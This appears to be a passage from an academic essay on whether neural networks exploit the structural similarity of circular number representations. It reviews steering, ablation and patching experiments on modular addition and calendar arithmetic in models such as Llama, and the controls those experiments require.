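In a hypothetical example, a network adds modulo 7 at frequency 1 and scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between the sum's point and the candidate's point. The experimenter turns the sum's point forward just before the output layer reads it. Neighbouring candidates are 51.4° apart, so the top-scoring candidate changes when the turn exceeds half that, 25.7°. If the extra turn is counted as part of the sum, the homomorphism measure H equals the cosine of the turn.

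| Turn | Answer to 5 + 4 | Best score | Second-best score | H | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20° | 2 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 100% |
| 30° | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 51.4° | 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0% |

A turn of 20° changes no answers, though it removes most of the margin. A turn of 30° adds the same amount to every sum and makes all 49 answers too high by one, so accuracy falls to zero, below the 14% expected from guessing. A turn of 51.4° moves the point exactly one step. The answers are still too high by one, but the full margin is restored and the network is as confident as it was before the turn.

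Suppose instead that the network stores its answers item by item, with one activation pattern for each. This table has seven entries, none of them for a point 30° past the angle of 2. At an intermediate angle like this, the network could give the old answer, the next answer or something unrelated, so the table hypothesis makes no prediction there.

A defender of the table can add a rule that the network reads each point as the nearest stored one. If the stored points lie in order around the circle, a table with this rule matches every row above. The experimenter has to turn both inputs to distinguish it from a network that adds angles. If each input turns by 20°, the angles add up to a turn of 40° and the answer rises by one. A table that first rounds each input to the nearest number would give the original answer. If each input turns by 30°, adding the angles still raises the answer by one,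 but the table reads each input as one too high, so its answer rises by two. The Pizza algorithm would behave like the Clock, since its output also depends on the total angle.

### Circles of weekdays and months

Language models also arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks break a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once.

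They then asked questions that amount to modular addition, such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles but does not use them successfully on these questions. It answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would produce.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe, a linear map from the five leading principal components of the activations at the day's token to a point on a unit circle. They replaced the day's point with the ideal point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. The new point was computed only from the other day's label, not copied from another run.

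In the early layers, this had almost the same effect as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than swapping in the five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

The circle that the autoencoder found without any arithmetic questions worked nearly as well as the fitted probe. At layer 8 of Mistral, steering on the autoencoder's circle gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe, where a more negative value means a stronger preference for the target. At layer 6, the autoencoder's circle still gave −2.32, while the probe fitted at layer 8 gave 0.03. Steering therefore works without fitting a circle to the test questions.

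Engels and colleagues also placed the point at 100 different angles and at distances from zero to twice the normal radius. They concluded from the days Mistral then ranked highest that it encodes the day in the angle. In a short conference summary, they call the circle causal and say that moving along it changes the output predictably. This is well supported for the day's token, but later layers could either add angles to the point or use it only to identify the day named in the prompt and then compute the answer another way.

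### The space between two weekdays

If later layers treat the weekday ring as a continuous angle, points between two days should have intermediate effects. Engels and colleagues saw signs of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea by steering in equal steps around the ring in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL.

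In Llama, steering at layer 2 changed the output little near each day of the week and rapidly between days. Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects the residual stream at layer 28, and found seven points of low sensitivity, one at each day. Their main prompts were ordinary sentences, but this step-like pattern also appeared on weekday arithmetic. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, probably because little computation remains between that layer and the output.

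In Llama, early and late clock times moved a day's activation around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by about 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 the other.

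These results do not refute exploited similarity. The week has only seven days, with none between Monday and Tuesday, so a homomorphism needs only seven points. But the results do make it less likely that Llama's later layers simply add an offset to a weekday angle. In an ideal Clock network, rotating an input at constant speed rotates the sum at constant speed, whereas Llama seems to pull intermediate points towards the nearest day. However, sensitivity is indirect evidence, and Gupta and colleagues attribute a large part of the pattern to the logits of the weekday names.

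### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the later computation in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model plain additions of numbers from 1 to 100, and asked it which month, weekday or hour comes a given offset after another, with offsets up to twice the length of the cycle. For offsets within one cycle, it correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

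Llama's errors are already evidence against rotation along a calendar circle. A circle has no first month, so four months after November should be as easy to find as four months after January. But Llama answered every month question correctly when the month's number (counting January as 1) plus the offset was at most 12, and only 55% correctly when the sum was larger. Larger sums also involve longer offsets, which may explain part of the gap.

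Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find small causal subspaces at the last token, separately for each task. Just before the layer-18 MLP, swapping the subspace for the named month gave the expected answer in 93.4% of cases, and swapping the subspace for the offset did so in 97.5%. Just after it, swapping the subspace for the named month worked far less often, but swapping a subspace for the answer worked in 85.2% of cases. For weekdays and hours, all the corresponding figures were at least 94%. In plain addition, the two inputs were harder to separate (62% and 64%), but the sum was just as easy to swap (97%). The layer-18 MLP therefore appears to combine the two inputs in all four tasks.

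A circular probe like the one of Engels and colleagues found no circle for the answer at the last token in this layer. It reliably found one only at layers 22 to 25, although the month named in the question had a circle at its own token throughout. A probe limited to five principal components can miss a circle, so patches between tasks provide stronger evidence.

When Feucht and colleagues patched the answer from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to write 14, the sum of 6 and August's month number, 8. It never wrote a month, and it gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March and would share a point on a month circle, yet patching them into addition produced different numbers. For questions where the model had named the wrong month, such as twenty months after October,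 the patch still produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. Many failures must therefore arise after the addition, when the model converts the sum into a month.

Patches in the other direction also worked. Inserting the sum from 6 + 8 into a month question should produce February. At layer 18, these patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on all three calendar tasks, and on months they did about as well as the model normally does.

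### Steering calendar answers with addition probes

Feucht and colleagues used the same sums to test phase steering directly. They trained probes on plain addition to read the sine and cosine of the sum at many periods, and the probes worked best at periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. To steer a calendar question towards a new sum n′, they set the activation on the circle for each chosen period T to the angle 2πn′/T.

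For example, four months after March is month 7, July. To make the model answer June, they steer the sum to 6. This means a half turn on the period-2 circle and turning back 72° on the period-5 circle and 36° on the period-10 circle. On a circle of months, the same change would mean turning back 30°. The probes were trained only on addition, so a month circle could not have shaped them.

Steering moved the probability to the intended answer in all four tasks when averaged over prompts. Results varied more across individual month questions. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

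The experimenters also had to place the steered point at ten times its usual distance from the centre. In an ideal Clock network the angle alone determines the answer, so the usual distance should be enough. The rest of the activation may still carry information about the original sum that a normal-sized change cannot outweigh. Alternatively, the probes' directions may only partly match those the later layers use, so that much of the change has no effect. Feucht and colleagues suggest that these features may not fully override later computation.

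A tenfold increase along the circles may weaken competing information as well as strengthen the signal. Llama rescales each activation to a standard size before a module uses it, so a large increase along the circles shrinks everything else, partly ablating the competing information. The experiment shows that the base-10 angles can control the answer when amplified, but it gives weaker evidence that they determine the answer at their normal strength.

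For weekdays, Feucht and colleagues had to count Monday as 5 to make the patches fit, but steering worked most consistently with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They have no good explanation for either choice. Choosing the numbering after seeing the results weakens the prediction, although a single numbering still has to fit all seven days.

### The 28 shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP that write mainly into the subspace for the sum. They found 28 for addition, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. All 16 neurons they found for months and all 15 for weekdays were among these 28, as were 25 of the 26 for hours. The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

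The table gives accuracy when the experimenters altered these neurons, with calendar offsets limited to one cycle.

| Task | Intact | Other neurons in the MLP set to zero | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
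| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Reversing the signs of the neurons' outputs is more revealing than setting them to zero. It keeps the size of each output but reverses its direction, which is a half turn on every circle. At period 10 a half turn is a change of 5, and at period 2 it swaps odd and even. At period 5 it is a change of 2.5, which doesn't correspond to a whole-number change. The circles then no longer match a single sum, so accuracy should fall further than when the neurons are set to zero, and it does in all four tasks. Evidently, a signal of the right strength doesn't help if its phase is wrong. The comparison is imperfect because some of the neurons have a nonzero average output, which the reversal also flips.

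In the month task, ablating only the two period-2 neurons moved probability from the correct month to neighbouring ones, whose numbers have the wrong parity, as one would expect if the model had lost information about whether numbers are odd or even.

The neurons also show part of how the two inputs combine, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's gated MLPs multiplies two weighted sums. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. For example, one neuron combines a signal for hours divisible by 5 with a signal for offsets that leave a remainder of 1.

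Although that neuron alone looks like an entry in a table, the six neurons with period 5 are too few for each of the 25 possible pairs of remainders to have its own. Each neuron writes in its own direction on the period-5 circle, and together their outputs point roughly to the correct remainder. Here the processing seems sensitive to how the two inputs combine, as Shea requires. In plain addition, however, all 28 neurons mix the two inputs in both of their sums, so the division of labour is less clear.

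### Which similarity the model uses

Llama therefore represents the months on a circle that matches their order and the return from December to January, but it does not use that circle to compute the sum. The layer-18 neurons instead use circles whose periods suit base-10 numbers, and a later stage turns 14 into February. Someone who saw only the month circle and a good score on month questions could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model computes the sum using the circle's similarity to the calendar.

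This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who replaced the day or month at its own token, long before the sum appears at the last token. Moving the point from August to September may just make the model look up 9 instead of 8. The circle would then label the months, but its order would play no part in the addition. The two studies also used different versions of Llama, and Feucht and colleagues do not claim that their mechanism exists in other models.

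The month circle may still have a use elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama converts a sum into a month, and the circle for the answer appears during that later stage. Llama could therefore use one similarity to name months and another to add. It would then resemble the small network whose embedding had a sixth circular frequency that later layers hardly used, except that in Llama the circle not used for addition is the most obvious one.

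### Fourier peaks without usable structure

The month circle in Llama is at least well formed. But a spectrum can also suggest number structure when the remainders cannot be recovered from the activations. *Convergent Evolution* compares models of about 300 million parameters (232 million for the smallest) trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They include a transformer, two modern recurrent designs (Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2) and an older one, the LSTM. All of them developed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the spectrum of their embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999.

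The researchers then trained linear classifiers to read a number's remainder from its embedding, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The scores below are for remainders modulo 10, the units digit, and cover two training methods, Muon and AdamW, and two classical word embeddings made from the same text.

| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
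| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not trained | near 0 |
| word2vec (word embedding) | 29.3 | |
| PPMI (word embedding) | 27.1 | |

A score of 85.4 corresponds to about 87% accuracy. The LSTM stayed near chance even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's score to 39 for remainders modulo 10 and to 85 for telling odd from even.

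*Convergent Evolution* gives a simple construction that explains how a large peak can go with an unreadable remainder. Place each number n on a line at

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is the number of whole times T goes into n. Take T = 10 and A = 1. If B is 0.001, all the numbers ending in 3 lie close to 3, and a few cuts in the line separate the ten units digits. If B is 20, the numbers lie along the line in their ordinary order, and those ending in 3 are scattered from one end to the other. For the numbers 0 to 999, no linear classifier can then exceed 10.9% accuracy. Yet the total power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases, because it depends only on A. The power measures how far apart the average positions of the ten groups are and ignores the spread within each group.

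When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, the transformer still developed nearly the same peaks, but the classifiers did no better than chance. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated texts, the score modulo 10 was 28.8. The frequency of numbers in text varies periodically, and a model can pick up that pattern without learning what distinguishes a number ending in 3 from one ending in 4.

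Models trained only on addition showed a similar split. With numbers of up to nine digits, which take several tokens, both training methods produced strong peaks and nearly perfect classification at 2, 5 and 10. With sums that fit in one token, the spectra varied between runs and classification stayed near chance. The likely reason is that the model must compute each token modulo 1000 when the answer spans several tokens, but not when it fits in one.

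These findings count against using S, the share of variance at key frequencies, as a measure of similarity. They don't show which information any model uses, because a classifier can read information that a model doesn't use, and later layers might extract information that a linear classifier misses. When the researchers trained the models further on six- and nine-digit addition, the transformer trained on the original text learned markedly faster than the one trained on text with random numbers, although both had the peaks. Readable remainders therefore went with faster learning, but the two models also differed in what else they had learned about numbers, so the remainders may not be the whole cause.

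### How steering meets the five requirements

Accuracy is the wrong measure for graded loss. In the toy case it drops from 100% to zero at a turn of 25.7°, while H declines smoothly. The size of the error follows the turn much better, since one step around the circle moves the answer by one and two steps move it by two. In the experiments of Feucht and colleagues, the average answer followed the target in this way across a range of sums. This is closer to proportional than deleting a series of frequencies can achieve, but it only partly meets the requirement for graded loss because of failures on individual prompts and plateaus around each weekday.

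Steering meets the isolation criterion best, where isolation means that the effect is specific to the angle. For a given prompt, Feucht and colleagues used the same enlarged radius for every target, so differences between the resulting answers must come from the angles. A general loss of signal could not change the answer to the same prompt from June to October at the same strength. The reversed signs of the 28 neurons also suggest that the effect is specific to the angle. But isolation is only partly met, because the enlarged radius is a side effect that ordinary activations do not have, and Engels and colleagues averaged away the rest of the activation.

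None of the steering experiments properly tests whether steering can improve accuracy. That would require taking questions for which the model computed the wrong sum and turning the sum to the correct angle. In the closest result, an ablation, accuracy on month offsets of 13 to 24 rose from 64.9% to 70.8% when every layer-18 MLP neuron except the 28 was set to zero. The ablation may have removed interference without making any angle more accurate.

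Nobody has tested stability either. The state for 14 leads to "14" in one prompt and to February in another, so several tasks share it, but it stands for the same whole number in both. Nobody gave the number or month symbols new meanings and checked whether a steered model then outperformed an intact one.

The success of addition probes on month questions and the small number of period-5 neurons are suggestive evidence about relational dependence. Steering the finished sum cannot settle the question, because a lookup table based on the nearest position would respond in the same way. The test with two turned inputs could settle it, and it could be tried in Llama, where the month and the offset occupy separately adjustable subspaces just before the layer-18 MLP. If both numbers are represented on base-10 circles, an experimenter could turn each forward by 0.4 of a unit, which is 14.4° at period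 10 and 28.8° at period 5. A model that adds the angles should move towards the next sum, while a model that first rounds each input should not.

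## Side effects of ablation and the controls for them

Deleting a circle from a network's activations removes the structural similarity, but it also shortens each activation, reduces the variation among the numbers, and gives the later layers values that may never have occurred in training. Any of these side effects could lower accuracy by itself.

Ablations can easily break both of Woodward's restrictions on interventions. The first is that an edit must affect success only through similarity. Ablations can break it because many language models rescale their activations. If a circle accounts for half of an activation's squared length, deleting it makes everything else in the activation about 41% larger after rescaling. The second is that the edit must be uncorrelated with other causes of success. Ablations can break it when a search picks the directions to edit because they change the answer,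 since the search then favours any influential direction, whether or not it is part of a circle.

### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers of causation call an intervention surgical if it changes only the intended variable, and fat-handed if it also changes other variables that matter to the outcome. The distinction is important in debates about mechanisms because a whole and its parts cannot vary independently. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) discuss Carl Craver's account of what makes a part relevant to a mechanism, which roughly requires that changing the part changes the mechanism's behaviour and that changing the behaviour changes the part. They argue that within Woodward's theory, this account implies either that no part is ever relevant or that being a relevant part is a form of causation. They suggest also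 requiring that every intervention on the behaviour is an intervention on some part. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* accepts that such interventions must be fat-handed, but warns that without further restrictions they do not settle which parts make up the mechanism.

Similarity raises the same difficulty. If the target stays fixed, an experimenter can change the similarity only by changing the vehicle, so interventions on the vehicle are unavoidably fat-handed in this respect. But an experimenter can often hold activation size or total variance constant while changing the similarity.

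### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Many side effects of ablation depend on the value that replaces the activation. Suppose a Clock network adds modulo 7 at frequency 1 and represents the first number, a, on a circle of radius 1 centred at (3, 0). The activation for a is (3 + cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)). The next layer subtracts the centre and uses the resulting angle. At the normal radius, the scores are ten times the usual cosines. The experimenter ablates only the activation for a.

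| Ablation | Value inserted in place of 4 | What it preserves | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.10, −0.43), the original | Everything | 100% | 0.05 |
| Mean | (3, 0) | The average activation | 14% | 1.95 |
| Resample | (3.62, −0.78), if the draw is 6 | Realistic values and their spread | 14% | 10.05 |
| Zero | (0, 0) | Neither | 14% | 27.7 |

Mean, resample and zero ablation all delete the same information, and accuracy falls to chance each time. The losses differ because the inserted values affect the next layer differently. The mean is at the centre of the circle and has no angle, so all seven candidates tie. A resampled value makes the network add the wrong number with high confidence. Zero lies three units from the centre, at 180°, so it has the same effect on the next layer as a number halfway between 3 and 4 at three times the normal strength.

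Li and Janson use "deletion" for the removal of information and "spoofing" for the effect of the inserted value. To reduce spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that gives the lowest average loss relative to the model's original predictions. A constant carries no information about the input, so deletion is complete. No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower loss, and any extra loss from another method must come from spoofing. In the example, the optimal constant is the centre of the circle, which is also the mean. In a real network the two can differ, and researchers search for the constant by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, starts that search at the mean.

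Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage measured with the three older methods therefore came from spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation so aggressive that a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

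The same reasoning applies to the loss of 24.3 that Nanda and colleagues found after setting the attention heads to zero. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.73, so missing information explains at most a fifth of it. Optimal ablation would measure the damage more fairly, but it would not isolate the effect of similarity, because it still removes the information that identifies each number.

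### Compensation by later layers

An ablation can also do less damage than the importance of the ablated part would suggest. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they resample the layer's output and let the later layers respond.

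The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation should also disrupt the layers that use the missing output. After the experimenters ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, which they call the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablation would make a layer that directly contributes 2 logits seem to contribute only 0.6.

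Earlier work on GPT-2 small found similar backup behaviour and suggested dropout as the cause. McGrath and colleagues saw it in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They caution that a small drop after ablation doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

For the causal test, compensation mainly makes negative results less reliable. Condition (M) requires only that success change in some background circumstances. An experimenter can create such circumstances by holding the later layers at their normal values during the ablation. If the answer then changes, the structure was contributing even though the ordinary ablation did little. Compensation is a concern for GPT-2-XL, which lost only two percentage points of accuracy when its MLPs lost their high frequencies, but not for the helix ablation in GPT-J, where the damage was severe.

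Redundancy can hide a component's contribution even when no later layer compensates for its removal. Rangamani removed single frequencies from the output weights of a recurrent network, which have no layer after them, and the remaining frequencies were enough to maintain performance.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, reports features that contribute to a model's answers without being necessary for them. The task, given to GPT-2 small, was again to choose the right name. Some features of a sparse autoencoder trained on 2,000 such prompts were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer. Deleting one of them reduced the right name's logit lead by an average of 0.67 on prompts with that answer, and hardly affected other prompts. Deleting 15 features together reduced the average lead only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly.

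The result with 15 features is weaker than it looks. The ten most selective features each belong to a different one of the 16 names, so deleting all ten probably removes at most one feature for the right answer on any prompt. If each deletion lowers the lead by 0.67 on one prompt in 16, ten deletions should lower the average lead by about 0.42. The measured drop was 0.39, so the test probably never removed many relevant features at once. Munigety worked alone on one small model with a small autoencoder, and the study has no control that deletes random features.

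The single deletions still show that losing a feature can remove about 18% of the logit lead without changing the answer. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features stayed active, but the average effect of deleting one fell from 0.89 to 0.42.

### Dormant pathways

Patching can produce a convincing result through directions that do nothing in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and construct a network with three hidden units to explain it. An input x sets the units to (x, 0, x), and the output is

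0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant (always 0), so only the third carries the signal.

An experimenter could also patch an activation from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). They differ by 4 in the first unit, so their projections on the diagonal differ by 4/√2. The patch therefore adds 2 to each of the first two units of the second activation, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had patched the third unit. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the dormant unit passes it to the output. All ordinary activations have h₂ = 0, so no input produces the patched state.

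Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, again on the task of choosing a name. The output weights of the layer 8 MLP discard at least 2,304 of 3,072 dimensions, so many directions there are disconnected from the output. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names in the sentence, in this MLP and in the residual stream. They measured how much of the model's logit preference each patch removed, where more than 100% means the preference reversed on average.

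| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction from the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, as expected from the toy example. The residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a faithful representation of name order.

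Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects h₃, the unit that really carries the signal. The part of h₃ that affects the output is the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and when they patch with this vector, the output rises only from 1 to 1.8. The rise is this small because the vector is shorter than length 1. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, which would raise the output to 5. With the same rescaling, the misleading diagonal also reaches 5, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden state. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the check is reliable. Makelov and colleagues note that a rotation of its hidden units would give the diagonal the role of h₃.

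Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as failing to find any relevant structure. In their own experiments, patching a direction in the residual stream changed the model's choice about 70% of the time. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components may share a signal, so a consistent shift in the logits matters even if it rarely changes the answer. They also trained a direction on a single pair of facts in an experiment on factual recall, and Wu and colleagues reasonably object that it could overfit that pair. Wu and colleagues agree that directions of the disputed kind will be common, but see them as an ordinary feature of distributed representations.

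The causal test depends little on whether "illusion" is the right word. Exploitation concerns what makes a network succeed in its ordinary runs, and an effect that appears only in a state outside those runs, such as (3, 2, 1), is poor evidence about them. Steering a number to another number's usual point on a circle largely avoids this problem, but in Llama, Feucht and colleagues had to steer to ten times the usual radius, where the problem remains.

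### A part with more effect than the whole

Patching the whole activation is a simple check on learned directions because it needs no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP, patching the direction had an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole activation had an effect of −8%, so the rest must have contributed about −55%. Makelov and colleagues describe this as the patch separating two subspaces that normally cancel.

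Training can favour directions that move the answer further than patching the whole activation does. Distributed alignment search often uses a cross-entropy objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. On a film-review task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared. Their results for directions just before the output come from fourteen models.

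GPT-J's helix passes this check on addition, since patching it had less effect than patching the whole activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the helix to the activations rather than to the effect of patching, so the fit did not favor a larger effect. The causal subspaces in Llama and Gemma need the check more because their selection depended on changes in the answer. Success rates alone may not reveal an excess effect, because a swap that produces the expected answer counts once, however far it moves the logits.

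### Alignment maps that fit too easily

To say that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map that translates its activations into the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs produce different activations and that suitable activations can produce any output. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would do and select an activation that gives the required output, so the map performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

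Their experiments confirm that this can happen. With non-linear maps, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the name task on 100% of interventions, although they had learned nothing. The smallest trained models in the Pythia family also matched it, although they cannot do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough, so the complexity of the map is still somewhat informative.

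A circle is a much more restricted hypothesis, because the plane, frequency and starting angle determine every number's position. But a linear map can also be too flexible. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and if the vectors for 100 numbers are linearly independent, some linear map sends them to any 100 points, including a perfect circle in random order. Testing the map on held-out numbers guards against this. So does predicting the activations from nine functions of the number, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did, because combinations of nine functions cannot reproduce 100 arbitrary activations. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network is another useful control.

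### Controls for arithmetic networks

Five controls would cover most of these side effects in a network that adds.

| Control | Expected result if similarity matters | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a random subspace of equal dimension | Much less damage than removing the circles | Riemenschneider and Frank; Juan and colleagues |
| Push activations off the circle by the same distance as a turn | The answer stays the same | Gupta and colleagues, on weekdays |
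| Vary the error in the angles at a fixed radius | Success falls steadily as the error grows | Feucht and colleagues, by steering |
| Test an unrelated task after the same edit | Performance stays the same | Nikankin and colleagues, in part |
| Scramble the phases but keep each frequency's power | Success falls | Feucht and colleagues, by reversing signs |

Ablating random subspaces is the most common control. The results range from almost no damage in Riemenschneider and Frank's addition-only networks to the loss of more than half of the effect in one of Gemma's tasks. For a fair comparison, the random directions should also carry as much variance as the circles.

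A push of equal length in another direction tests whether the direction of a change matters. On a circle of radius 1, turning a number modulo 7 by one step moves its point by 0.87, and an ideal Clock network's answer is then off by one. Moving the point 0.87 straight outwards instead keeps the angle and the answer the same and increases the margin. In Llama, Gupta and colleagues found the reverse pattern for weekdays, where a push off the ring changed the predicted hour much more than an equal movement along it. But predicting an hour is not modular addition, so the control still needs to be run on sums.

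Feucht and colleagues came closest to testing increasing amounts of angle error. They steered to a range of angles, all at the same enlarged radius, but they chose new target angles and did not make the existing ones less accurate.

Testing the network on an unrelated task shows whether an ablation damages it in general. Nikankin and colleagues compared problems that a heuristic covers with problems it doesn't, but both kinds were arithmetic. A stricter control for the helix would use a task without numbers, such as choosing a name. Calendar questions would be unsuitable in Llama because they use the same neurons as addition. A small network trained only on addition would first have to learn a second, unrelated task.

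Phase scrambling keeps the strength of every frequency and changes only the angles. If the embedding at frequency k is α cos(2πka/p) + β sin(2πka/p), the experimenter picks a random angle δ for that frequency and replaces the coefficient vectors by

α′ = α cos δ + β sin δ, β′ = β cos δ − α sin δ.

Every number's point at that frequency turns by δ, and |α′|² + |β′|² equals |α|² + |β|², so the variance share S does not change. For example, in a network that adds modulo 7 with equal weight on frequencies 1 and 2, the turns might shift the sum one answer forward at frequency 1 and one answer back at frequency 2. The candidate two above the correct answer then scores highest, with 1.25, while the correct answer scores 0.40. The network gets every question wrong, although each circle is as large and regular as before.

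The sign reversals in Llama were a partial version of this control, since they produced half turns. Random turns would be a cleaner test, and one could apply them to the embeddings of a small network before the later layers process them. A fall in accuracy would show that the strength of the frequencies is not enough for success. It would not rule out a lookup table, because a lookup table would also fail on the turned points.

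## Whether similarity, the vehicle or mere detection explains the drop

Suppose an experimenter removes the circles from a network that adds. Accuracy on sums collapses, but an unrelated task is unaffected, and removing random directions of equal variance does no harm. The network's addition must depend on something about the circles, but there are three possible explanations. It may depend on the similarity between the circles and the numbers. It may depend on the vehicle alone, in which case the later layers need activations of a certain form and the resemblance to numbers explains nothing further. Or it may depend on detection, in which case each point on the circle is only a label for one number, and its position among the other points makes no difference.

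### The vehicle or the relation

An experimenter can change similarity only by changing the vehicle or the target. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski consider the objection that crediting the vehicle's own structure would therefore be simpler. The same objection applies to networks, since an ablation changes the activations (the vehicle) but not the numbers (the target).

They reply that the same change to a rat's map may help in one maze and hurt in another. They support this with two constraints that Woodward places on causal claims. A causal relation should be systematic, so that we can say which values of the cause go with which values of the effect, and stable, so that it holds in a wide range of background conditions.

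Now let X be the structure of the vehicle, with a different value for each pattern the map could have. We cannot pair these values with degrees of success, because the effect of each pattern depends on the maze. If X is instead the degree of similarity, higher values go with greater success in every maze, at least until more detail stops helping.

Any measure of fit between a system and its surroundings would have part of this stability. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say that changes in the target cannot break the dependence because the value of X already takes the target into account. The same is true of the fit between a smoke alarm's signal and the presence of smoke. The reply therefore counts against the vehicle explanation but does not establish which kind of fit matters.

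### What changing the target means in arithmetic

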